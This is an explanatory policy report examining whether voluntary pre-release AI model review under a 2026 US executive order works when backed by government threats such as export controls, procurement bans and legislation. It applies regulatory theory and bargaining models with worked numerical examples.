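# Do voluntary AI safety commitments work when governments can coerce?

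## How voluntary review of AI models works and what threats stand behind it

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a safety promise that no law requires a company to make. Since 2024 the most closely watched of these has been pre-release review, in which leading developers let a government or other outside body test a new AI model before they release it. Testers focus mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and in Britain it is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both work by agreement with developers, and neither can force a company to hand over a model.

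On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to submit their most capable models for review. Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the result in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only.

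Legally, the two acts are compatible. Section 3(c) covers only what "this section" authorizes, so it does not limit agencies' powers under other laws. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves those powers and denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. A company that took Section 3(c) to mean that the government would not stop its releases was relying on a political promise. Such promises matter a good deal here because a threat also depends on assurance, the promise that a firm that cooperates will be spared. Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for almost two years.

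### From two memoranda to an executive order

The arrangement began on 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the government would get access to major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for a company that withdraws and no duty to act on the institute's suggestions.

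On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities; MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes terms that go further than those of 2024 in a few ways. Developers frequently supply versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals would keep evaluators from seeing what the model could do if someone got around them. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings. By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

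The stated purpose also changed, from safety research and safety improvements in 2024 to national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the government's understanding of international competition in 2026. The Commerce Department removed the 2026 announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal.

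Five developers had already signed when the executive order was issued. Its immediate cause was Anthropic's model Mythos. In April the company announced that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and held it back from general release. Officials then began discussing compulsory vetting, which Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared to drug approval.

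The legal basis for compelling review looked weak. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined three statutes a president might use. They gave most attention to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritize contracts, fund production and gather information from industry, but found no clear authority in it to make a company disclose a model. They dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 more briefly, because using either would require an interpretation that courts would probably reject. They proposed a voluntary review window of two or three weeks before release instead. The statutes they examined did not include export-control law, which the Commerce Department used five weeks later.

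The order Trump signed was milder than the draft he had pulled in May. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the signed version cut the review window from 90 days to 30 and added the clause against licensing, amid worries about slowing American firms.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Review starts with a classified set of tests for how well AI models perform advanced cyber tasks. Section 3(a) of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the tests and set the level of skill above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Cyber capability is the order's only criterion, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.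 Just Security defends this narrow scope on the grounds that cyber skill is comparatively easy to test, since a model either exploits a real vulnerability or fails to, whereas evaluators still argue about how to measure help with a bioweapon.

The director of the NSA makes the designation in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, the sentence granting this power lets the director choose the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as also letting the director decide whether each model meets that threshold, and objects that one official would then both write the standard and apply it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors because they take no money from the developers.

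A developer that wants to take part can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", not before public release, as much of the press reported. Because the public gets the model after these selected organisations, the delay to the open market can exceed 30 days, according to the law firm Fenwick's guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If the partner phase took three weeks, for example, a full government window would open about seven weeks before the public launch. The order does not provide for a developer that skips the partner phase.

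The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is defensive. An organisation that runs critical infrastructure can use the model to find its own weak points before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that should get this kind of help. There are no public criteria for who qualifies. Early access to the strongest models is very valuable, so a say in who gets it also brings influence over the industry.

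Section 3 of the order specifies no consequences for a bad result. It gives officials no power to hold back a model that worries them and sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. Any pressure on companies to join, or to wait when asked, must come from outside Section 3.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The order left the working rules to a "voluntary framework", which officials finished by the early August 2026 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff briefed a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. The White House would not publish the framework, and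 Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details.

Outsiders therefore rely on people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the fullest account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and access for "employees" is limited. Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan inferred that the limits apply to the developer's own staff, which would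 be a serious restriction because companies often use a new model internally for weeks before launch, but the word could also refer to government workers. Officials from several offices conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. They asked for models as close to launch as possible and discouraged early versions.

The framework excludes open models, which leaves a large gap. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for them. Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not opt in, because they knew too little about what they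 would be joining.

Efforts to make the text public continued through the autumn without success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Twenty-eight organisations wrote to the president on 9 September asking him to publish it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

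The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document of 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The exemptions officials claimed for that document include one for classified information. This is odd, because in August a White House official had defended the secrecy to Axios by saying that unclassified things need not be broadcast to everyone. Either officials classified some of the text later or the August remark was imprecise. No release had been reported by early December.

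### What a government could do to a company that refuses

A background threat is a penalty, restriction or new law that a government could impose if voluntary cooperation fails. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the effect of such threats, which is that private parties regulate themselves because the state might otherwise do it for them. There are at least four such threats in the United States, and they differ in how fast they work and whom they can reach.

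Export controls are the fastest of these threats to carry out. They restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, and US rules can treat a foreign national's access to controlled technology as an export even when it happens inside the country. The Brennan Center (2026) described the June measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. For a product used by the general public, such a ban can amount to a ban on the product itself, because the developer would have to check every user's nationality to keep serving everyone else. The Commerce Department can impose such a measure on a single company without a new vote in Congress, even if that company takes part in voluntary review, as Anthropic did through its testing agreement.

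A procurement ban threatens a developer's revenue. The federal government is a large customer for many developers, as Fenwick notes, and an agency can decline to buy or can write harsher terms into its contracts. The government can go further by designating a company a "supply chain risk", which can shut it out of defence work and give other contractors a reason to drop it. The Defense Department has been in court over its attempt to do this to Anthropic, in a dispute that began in February 2026 over the terms of a military contract. Although the dispute was not about pre-release review, it showed other developers that the government was prepared to use this tool against a domestic AI company. The threat is weak against a firm that sells little to the government or to its contractors.

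New legislation is slower, and it would bind companies that never volunteered. By August 2026 members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Senators told the administration in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that rigorous and predictable evaluation "requires a statutory framework". Companies can respond to such a threat by offering voluntary action to prevent or weaken legislation. Ball and Frazier recommended their testing window to developers partly because they considered it the option most likely to prevent a mandatory one.

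Lawsuits and enforcement of existing law depend on what the government learns about a company. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. Claims Journal (2026) pointed out that CAISI's wider testing could therefore lead to new enforcement. A developer that hands over a model with its safeguards off is, at least in principle, helping to build a record that someone could use against it. Of the four threats, this one is most closely tied to the review itself, and it grows as the testing improves.

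Officials can also simply make a request, with any of these in the background. In late June the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The same week, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it did so because the government had asked. No official had to cite a statute. It is hard to know how much OpenAI was motivated by fear, agreement about the risk, or the wish for good relations with a customer, and a good part of the dispute about voluntary commitments is over the mix of such motives.

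### Participation, safety gain and candor

Supporters and critics of these arrangements often argue about different things because "it works" can refer to participation, a safety gain, or candor. Participation means that a firm joins a voluntary arrangement, whatever it does afterward. A safety gain is a reduction in risk that would not have happened without the arrangement. Candor means that a firm looks for problems and tells the reviewer what it finds, including anything damaging.

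Participation is easy to observe, and officials like to report it. Five developers with agreements, 40 evaluations and a full briefing room show participation, but they are also compatible with symbolic compliance, in which a company formally joins or reports while changing little in practice. The August request for models close to launch makes this a real possibility. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves the developer less time to retrain it and more reason to treat a bad result as a problem of timing.

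Showing that voluntary review improves safety requires knowing what would have happened without it. If companies that sign up for review have better safeguards, review may have improved those safeguards, or careful companies may have been more willing to sign up. The second possibility, called a selection effect, is a problem for all research on voluntary programmes. Strong threats reduce the problem in one respect, because they bring in reluctant companies too, but with nearly every leading American developer taking part, hardly any companies are left for comparison.

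A company frightened by government threats may join a review at once and quietly fix the problems its staff find, which improves safety, but still tell the government as little as it can. It may also stop looking for problems, since it doesn't have to disclose those it hasn't found. Reviewers can make up for some of this by running their own tests, particularly on a model without safeguards. They are much less able to learn what happened during training, what employees worried about, or which internal experiments a manager decided not to run.

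## The case that a credible threat makes voluntary commitments work

Some scholars think voluntary programmes work best with a strong threat behind them, an argument Segerson (2018) reviewed in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*. Careful testing takes a developer's time and money, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A developer that delays a release to fix a problem may also lose customers to one that doesn't. If companies can refuse without consequence, they will tend to promise only what they were going to do anyway.

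When a government threatens to legislate, a company compares a voluntary commitment with the law it would otherwise face, rather than with doing nothing. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) makes this point about polluters, which sign agreements because they cost less than the law would, though they can still be expensive. People who hold this view expect threats to work this way, so they don't count it against the view when a company joins a review out of fear.

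Most of the theory was developed for pollution, which officials can often measure. How well it applies to AI depends partly on how much it relies on officials being able to measure the problem.

### Self-regulation in the shadow of hierarchy

In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl use "hierarchy" to mean the decisions of legislatures and executives, citing the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. The "shadow" of these decisions can include rewards as well as threats. In their account, a firm's response to a threat depends on how likely legislators are to act and on what they would do.

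Governments have reason to leave the work to firms instead of legislating straight away, because firms often know more than officials and can adapt faster. For example, European officials needed the paper and plastic industries' own experts to deal with the technical problems of recycling. The same is probably true of frontier AI, where the developer employs the people who trained the model and holds the records of how they did it.

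However, the same expertise makes firms hard to supervise. Héritier and Lehmkuhl use principal-agent theory, which studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf, to hypothesize that officials have less control over firms when the technology is more complex. A government therefore has the most reason to rely on self-regulation in the fields where firms can most easily get away with doing it badly. The threat of coercion is supposed to make up for this weaker control.

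Most of the case studies that Héritier and Lehmkuhl introduce support the idea. In European energy policy, the Commission worked through a forum of regulators and companies but kept the option of legislating, and used it to break deadlocks. In the European "social dialogue", where employers' associations and trade unions negotiate agreements on labour policy, the Commission could refuse to endorse a weak agreement. This power was seldom much use, because a refusal would have damaged the credibility of the whole arrangement, and the results were not very effective. A government that has publicly praised a voluntary scheme for AI could be in a similar position. In competition policy, Lehmkuhl attributed the improvement to the Commission's manoeuvring against the member states rather than to any shadow of hierarchy.

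### Two European industries

The closest test of the theory is a comparison of the European paper and PVC plastics industries. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied why these industries adopted environmental self-regulation and how well it worked. The PVC firms acted in response to the threat of new legislation, and the paper firms in response to the threat of stricter legislation. Pressure from campaign groups mattered only for the PVC firms.

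Government control weakened once the industries had headed off legislation. Officials did not strictly monitor the schemes, formally recognize them or punish poor results. Self-regulation then achieved little in the plastics industry. The paper industry did better under equally loose supervision, and Héritier and Eckert attribute the difference to stronger market incentives.

The plastics case is fairly good evidence for the theory, since the scheme appeared under a threat and performed poorly once the threat had faded. The paper case fits the theory less well, because that industry performed well with hardly any threat. Both industries faced a threat at the outset, so we can't tell from comparing them what either would have done without one.

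Héritier and Lehmkuhl define "performance" as decisions and the first steps to carry them out, such as spending money or hiring staff. They leave out long-term changes in behaviour. By that standard, an AI developer that signed a testing agreement and handed over a model would already be performing well. The cases are therefore stronger evidence about participation than about safety gains.

### The enforcement pyramid

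Officials also have to decide how to use a threat from day to day. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed escalating sanctions in steps, a model known as the enforcement pyramid. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) describes it as arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. The regulator always starts at the base of the pyramid, with conversation and appeals to the firm's sense of responsibility. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to harsher measures, keeping coercion as the last resort. A simple pyramid might start with a meeting with the manager, followed by a formal warning, a fine and finally the loss of a licence.

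The upper levels of a regulatory pyramid are there mainly to make the lower ones work. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* argues that firms solve problems cooperatively at the base when they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. Its examples include a pyramid for Australian nursing homes from the 1980s. The regulator also has to de-escalate, so Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* recommends a tit-for-tat approach that is tough on firms that stop cooperating and forgiving toward firms that start again. He calls regulators who can do this "Benign Big Guns". They can rely on persuasion because they have severe sanctions and, crucially, a range of milder ones.

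Milder sanctions matter because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will hesitate to use it over a minor failure, and firms know this. The United States has few intermediate sanctions for AI. At the mild end, officials make requests, as the White House did of Meta in June 2026. Near the severe end, they have export controls and the supply-chain designation. Harsher contract terms might count as an intermediate step for companies that sell to the government, but Section 3 of the executive order sets out no steps in between. A developer has little basis for predicting what will happen if it hands over a model late or withholds a test result.

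The pyramid depends on attitudes as well as sanctions. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* hypothesizes that the approach succeeds when regulators can align the law with what the people they regulate think is right. Those people may support what the rule requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, or agree about who deserves blame. Braithwaite regards listening and flexibility as more fundamental than the pyramid, so an arrangement consisting only of threats would not be what he had in mind.

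### How a threat becomes a bargain

The economists Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled this argument as a negotiation between a regulator and a polluting firm in which legislation may follow if the talks fail. Segerson and Wu (2006) explain that the two sides bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut, and that an industry representative can take the firm's place.

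Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off. The firm generally cuts more pollution when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreed cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, set out a model of this type in full. In its simplest form, where the firm has done nothing on its own beforehand, two inequalities are enough. Let *a* be the effort that the firm promises, C(*a*) its cost, L the effort that a law would require, and *p* the probability that the law passes after the talks fail. The firm accepts if

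C(*a*) ≤ *p* × C(L)

so the promised effort must cost no more than the firm expects to lose by taking its chances with the legislature. The regulator puts a value U(*a*) on the effort. Getting a law passed takes staff, evidence and time, at a cost *g*. The regulator accepts if

U(*a*) ≥ *p* × U(L) − *g*

The first inequality gives the most effort the firm will agree to, and the second gives the least the regulator will accept. In this model, the firm's maximum is always higher than the regulator's minimum. Each additional unit of effort costs the firm more than the one before, so the firm prefers a certain, moderate effort to a gamble between none and a lot. The regulator also prefers the certain outcome, because the first improvements are worth more than later ones and an agreement avoids a legislative fight.

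Bargaining power determines where the deal falls between the floor and the ceiling. If the firm has all of it, the regulator does no better than it would by going to the legislature. If the regulator has all of it, the firm is no better off than it would have expected to be by refusing.

This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the legislature is unreliable. If it were certain to pass the best possible law, the regulator would have no reason to bargain. The second is that the regulator wants what is best for society, which Fleckinger and Glachant assume explicitly because they are asking which policy such a regulator should choose. An official who used the same threat to win a contract dispute or help a favoured company might get plenty of cooperation, but there would be no reason to expect that cooperation to improve safety.

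### A worked example

The following example is a simplified version of the bargain, made up for this report rather than taken from any of these papers. Suppose that safety effort *a* costs a company *a*², so 5 units cost 25 and 10 units cost 100. If the company refuses a deal, a law follows with probability *p*. The law would require 10 units of effort and cost the company 150, compared with 100 for the same effort done voluntarily, because the company would have less choice of method and would also have to pay for lawyers and paperwork.

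Refusing therefore has an expected cost of 150*p*, and the company will accept any effort up to √(150*p*). At a 20% chance of a law, the expected cost is 30 and the company will accept up to 5.5 units of effort. At a 50% chance, the expected cost is 75 and the limit rises to 8.7 units.

If a regulator who cares only about effort refuses a deal, it gets 10 units with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. That averages 10*p*, so it accepts any deal above that. The deal can fall anywhere between 2 and 5.5 units when *p* is 20%, and between 5 and 8.7 when *p* is 50%. A regulator who bargains badly at 50% gets about 5 units, which is no better than the average result of trying for a law but still 5 units more than the company would have supplied with no threat.

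At 80% the company would accept as much as 11 units, more than the law would require, because the law has other costs. Glachant reaches a related result in a model where the firm must lobby to soften a law. A firm that always keeps its agreements will promise more than the legislature would have demanded, to save the cost of lobbying, but still less than would be best for society.

Some evidence suggests that the size of the threat matters in practice. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, tested threat-backed schemes in laboratory experiments and found that the results depended critically on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could communicate. Outside the laboratory, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership of conservation groups as a rough measure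 of the threat of regulation and found that firms cut toxic releases when that threat grew.

### Assurance, the other half of the threat

In the example so far, a company that cooperates is never punished. Suppose instead that the state punishes a cooperating company with probability *q*, and that this punishment also costs 150. Cooperating now costs *a*² + 150*q*, while refusing still costs 150*p*. The most the company will accept falls to √(150(*p* − *q*)). With *p* at 50% and *q* at 30%, that is 5.5 units, the same as under a 20% threat when cooperating companies are never punished.

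| Chance of a law if the company refuses | Chance of punishment if it cooperates | Least the regulator accepts | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 5 | 8.7 |
| 80% | 0% | 8 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 30% | 5 | 5.5 |

The last row assumes that punishing a cooperative company does nothing for safety, so the regulator's minimum stays at 5. The room for a deal shrinks from 3.7 units to about half a unit, and once *q* passes one third, no deal is acceptable to both sides. The company's effort depends on the gap between *p* and *q*. A government that becomes more willing to use its powers against companies whether or not they cooperate raises both numbers, so it can look much more threatening without getting any more effort.

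In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a regulator who signs a voluntary agreement promises to refrain from further policies. They regard this assurance as the key difference between an agreement and a firm's unilateral action. In practice, governments have offered very different amounts of assurance. The US Environmental Protection Agency officially offered neither a threat nor an assurance in its 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the agency's description of the programme as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that stayed out would get no special scrutiny and those that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement. The agency's later Performance Track programme gave members explicit rewards, including less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster review of water permits.

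The American AI arrangement offers less than Performance Track did, because a developer that takes part is still exposed to measures under other laws. When the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June 2026, other developers had some reason to raise their estimate of *q*. They would raise it a good deal if they saw no way to avoid the same treatment, but might hardly change it if they attributed the controls to something peculiar to Anthropic.

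It is also harder for a large government to give assurance than to make a threat. Several American agencies can seriously harm a developer, and any one of them can carry out a threat on its own, but a promise to leave the developer in peace holds only if all of them keep it.

### Credibility and a target that officials can check

Even a severe penalty has little effect if firms doubt that officials will use it. In the paper and plastics cases, the Commission's environment department would have preferred legislation, while its enterprise department thought self-regulation was desirable. This disagreement made the threat of legislation less credible. Héritier and Lehmkuhl take this as support for the more general hypothesis that conflict among the officials in charge weakens their control over firms.

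American developers could reasonably have doubted the threat in the spring of 2026. Ball and Frazier had found no clear authority for compulsory review in the statutes they examined, and Congress had passed nothing. The export controls in June would have removed much of that doubt because they showed the government could take a leading model offline without a new law. The controls therefore strengthened the threat but also weakened the assurance, raising both *p* and *q* in the example. We can't tell from the theory alone which rose more.

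The number of companies also matters. When a threatened law would bind a whole industry, each firm would like the others to make the effort that prevents it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free riding can make an agreement less likely. It need not prevent one, though. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry facing a tax if it missed an environmental target, and found that some firms would still have an incentive to take part. The industry as a whole prefers this to the tax, although it does not meet the target at the lowest possible cost. However, Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that in negotiations with several firms, the firm most hostile to environmental controls essentially determines the outcome.

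Threats against individual companies avoid part of this problem. A developer that stays out of review can't rely on the others' participation to protect it if officials can name it publicly or restrict only its products. This is an advantage of the American government's tools, and it may help explain why participation spread quickly among the leading developers. But the power to single out one company also gives officials more opportunities to punish a company that has cooperated.

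Officials must also be able to tell whether a firm has done what it promised. In the models, effort is one number that both sides can see. Pollution often comes close to this, but only parts of AI safety do. Officials know whether and when a developer gave them access to an AI model, and they can test whether it exploits a software vulnerability. They have much more trouble judging how hard the developer looked for problems.

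If the bargaining theory is right, a credible threat should get officials more of whatever they can check. In pre-release review, that means first access to the model, then perhaps fixes for specific weaknesses that testers find and can retest. The theory gives no reason to expect firms to be candid about what testers can't see, since keeping quiet about it doesn't make a penalty more likely. Its supporters could reply that access is still worth having, since reviewers can run their own tests.

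### A threat that lasts after the signing

Voluntary agreements are seldom legally binding. Glachant, writing in 2004, knew of only a few exceptions, in the Netherlands and Belgium. If a firm breaks its promise, the regulator's one remedy is to go back to the legislature, and the resulting penalty comes later. In Glachant's model the firm therefore keeps its promise only if

C(*a*) ≤ *d* × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying against it)

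where *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for firms that care less about future costs.

A firm in this model will sign any agreement, however demanding, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of whether commitments work. It signs a mild agreement because keeping it costs less than complying with the law would, and a harsh one because signing delays the law and the firm can break its word later. When the regulator doesn't know how much weight the firm gives to future costs, it can't tell from the signature whether the firm intends to comply.

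AI developers may be tempted to stall in this way. New models replace old ones within months, and a company that expects a few months' lead to be very valuable might accept a restriction next year to avoid one this year. But the tools used in 2026 work much faster than legislation. A government that can restrict a model within days of a broken promise has less of this problem than Glachant's regulator, who has to wait for a legislature.

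A threat can also fade for political reasons, as happened with the European plastics scheme. The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of the effect. A company might promise 8.7 units of effort when the chance of a law is 50%. If the chance drops to 20% before the company has done the work, keeping the promise costs 75, while breaking it has an expected cost of 30. The company then has reason to do no more than 5.5 units, even though the agreement hasn't changed.

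The need for a lasting threat is in some tension with the need for assurance. A regulator who promises never to legislate gives up the means of holding the firm to its word, while one who keeps every option open gives the firm no assurance. The usual answer is a conditional promise, under which the firm is safe as long as it does what it agreed to do, and both sides know in advance what would end that protection. Tit-for-tat enforcement and the enforcement pyramid both depend on this kind of promise. To make one, officials need a published standard and some way of checking whether firms meet it, but the White House has kept its framework private.

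## The case that voluntary programmes forestall law and produce compliance for show

When a government threatens to pass a demanding law, a company may be able to avoid it by making a small voluntary commitment. Officials can then announce the commitment, but the public loses most of what the law would have provided. Sceptics of voluntary programmes think this is the usual result. They also expect each company to leave the hard work to its competitors, and they suspect that some of the most eager members join because they have something to hide.

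### Doing just enough to stop a law

People who want a law have to organize, raise money and persuade legislators, which is expensive. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett built the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* around this cost. In the model, consumers decide whether to enter politics much as a business decides whether to enter a market, and firms try to keep them out. Firms usually deter a business rival by making entry less attractive, but they can keep consumers out of politics by making them better off, until a law would add too little to be worth fighting for.

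Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, lobbying for it would cost 40, and lobbying always succeeds. If companies do nothing, the public lobbies for the law and gains 60. If companies take voluntary steps worth 61, the law would add only 39, less than lobbying would cost, so nobody lobbies. The public gains 61 instead of 60, and the companies avoid the rest of the law. Both sides are better off, so forestalling a law is not in itself harmful.

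The public does worse as lobbying gets more expensive. At a cost of 80, companies need to offer only a little over 20, and at any cost above 100 they can offer nothing. The public also does worse if it overestimates the voluntary steps. If people believe the steps are worth 61 when they are worth 15, they won't lobby, and they end up with 15 instead of 60. This is a serious problem for AI, because voters can hardly put a value on a 30-day review when the White House won't publish the rules.

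Early voluntary effort can do harm even when everyone is well informed. In the model by Fleckinger and Glachant, the regulator can raise the chance of a law, *p*, by campaigning harder for it. The regulator stops when

*g*′(*p*) = U(L) − U(*r*)

where *r* is what the firm has already done on its own. The right side is what the law would still add, and the left side is the cost of raising the chance slightly further. If the campaign costs 50*p*², for example, the left side is 100*p*. A law that would add 80 is then worth pursuing up to an 80% chance. If the firm moves first and closes half the gap, the law would add only 40 and the regulator settles for a 40% chance. The firm now faces half the threat when negotiations begin.

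Fleckinger and Glachant found that this leaves society worse off when the regulator later signs a voluntary agreement, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. The harm also disappears if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing. American AI policy followed the harmful sequence fairly closely, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing almost two years before officials wrote the 2026 order.

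There is some evidence that voluntary programmes weaken support for new law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The experiments measured what people wanted, not how often legislatures drop bills as a result.

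On 29 September 2026, executives of nearly every leading American AI company (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. The companies promised to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). However, the accord includes a statement that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", which companies that only wanted to prevent a law would probably have left out.

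In June, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expected American developers to take part in testing "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later", according to a summary of his analysis in PPC Land (2026).

### How 90 days became 30

Companies also influenced the terms of the June order before Trump signed it. An earlier draft would have given the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony while executives he had invited were travelling to Washington.

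Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the AI adviser David Sacks had all spoken to Trump the previous night or that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation". Another questioned why the Treasury would lead the work on software vulnerabilities, and whether the 90 days would prevent companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The industry was divided, since OpenAI reportedly supported the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

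The order that Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days, down from 90, so those who had wanted 14 days got most of the cut they sought. Politico, in a passage quoted by Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called this the industry's "latest victory in its push to avert heavier federal oversight". Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought it was a minor win. In his view, Sacks had delayed the order and Trump then signed practically the same document.

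Accounts differ on whether the draft's 90-day review would have been mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes it as mandatory, but PPC Land and Axios, which was reporting at the time, describe it as voluntary. If they are right, companies lobbied hard to shorten a review they would have been free to refuse.

Companies would have had little reason to fight over the programme's length if it had been purely for show. Cooksey mentions a fear that the voluntary system would later become mandatory, which would explain the effort. The episode is good evidence that companies can weaken a voluntary programme, but weaker evidence that they used the programme to stop a law. However, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that signing the order let the White House put off a decision on new rules.

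### Leaving the work to competitors

Companies can free ride on one another's reputation as well as on efforts to prevent a law. Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that firms in an industry share a reputation whether they like it or not. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the shares of other chemical companies fell too.

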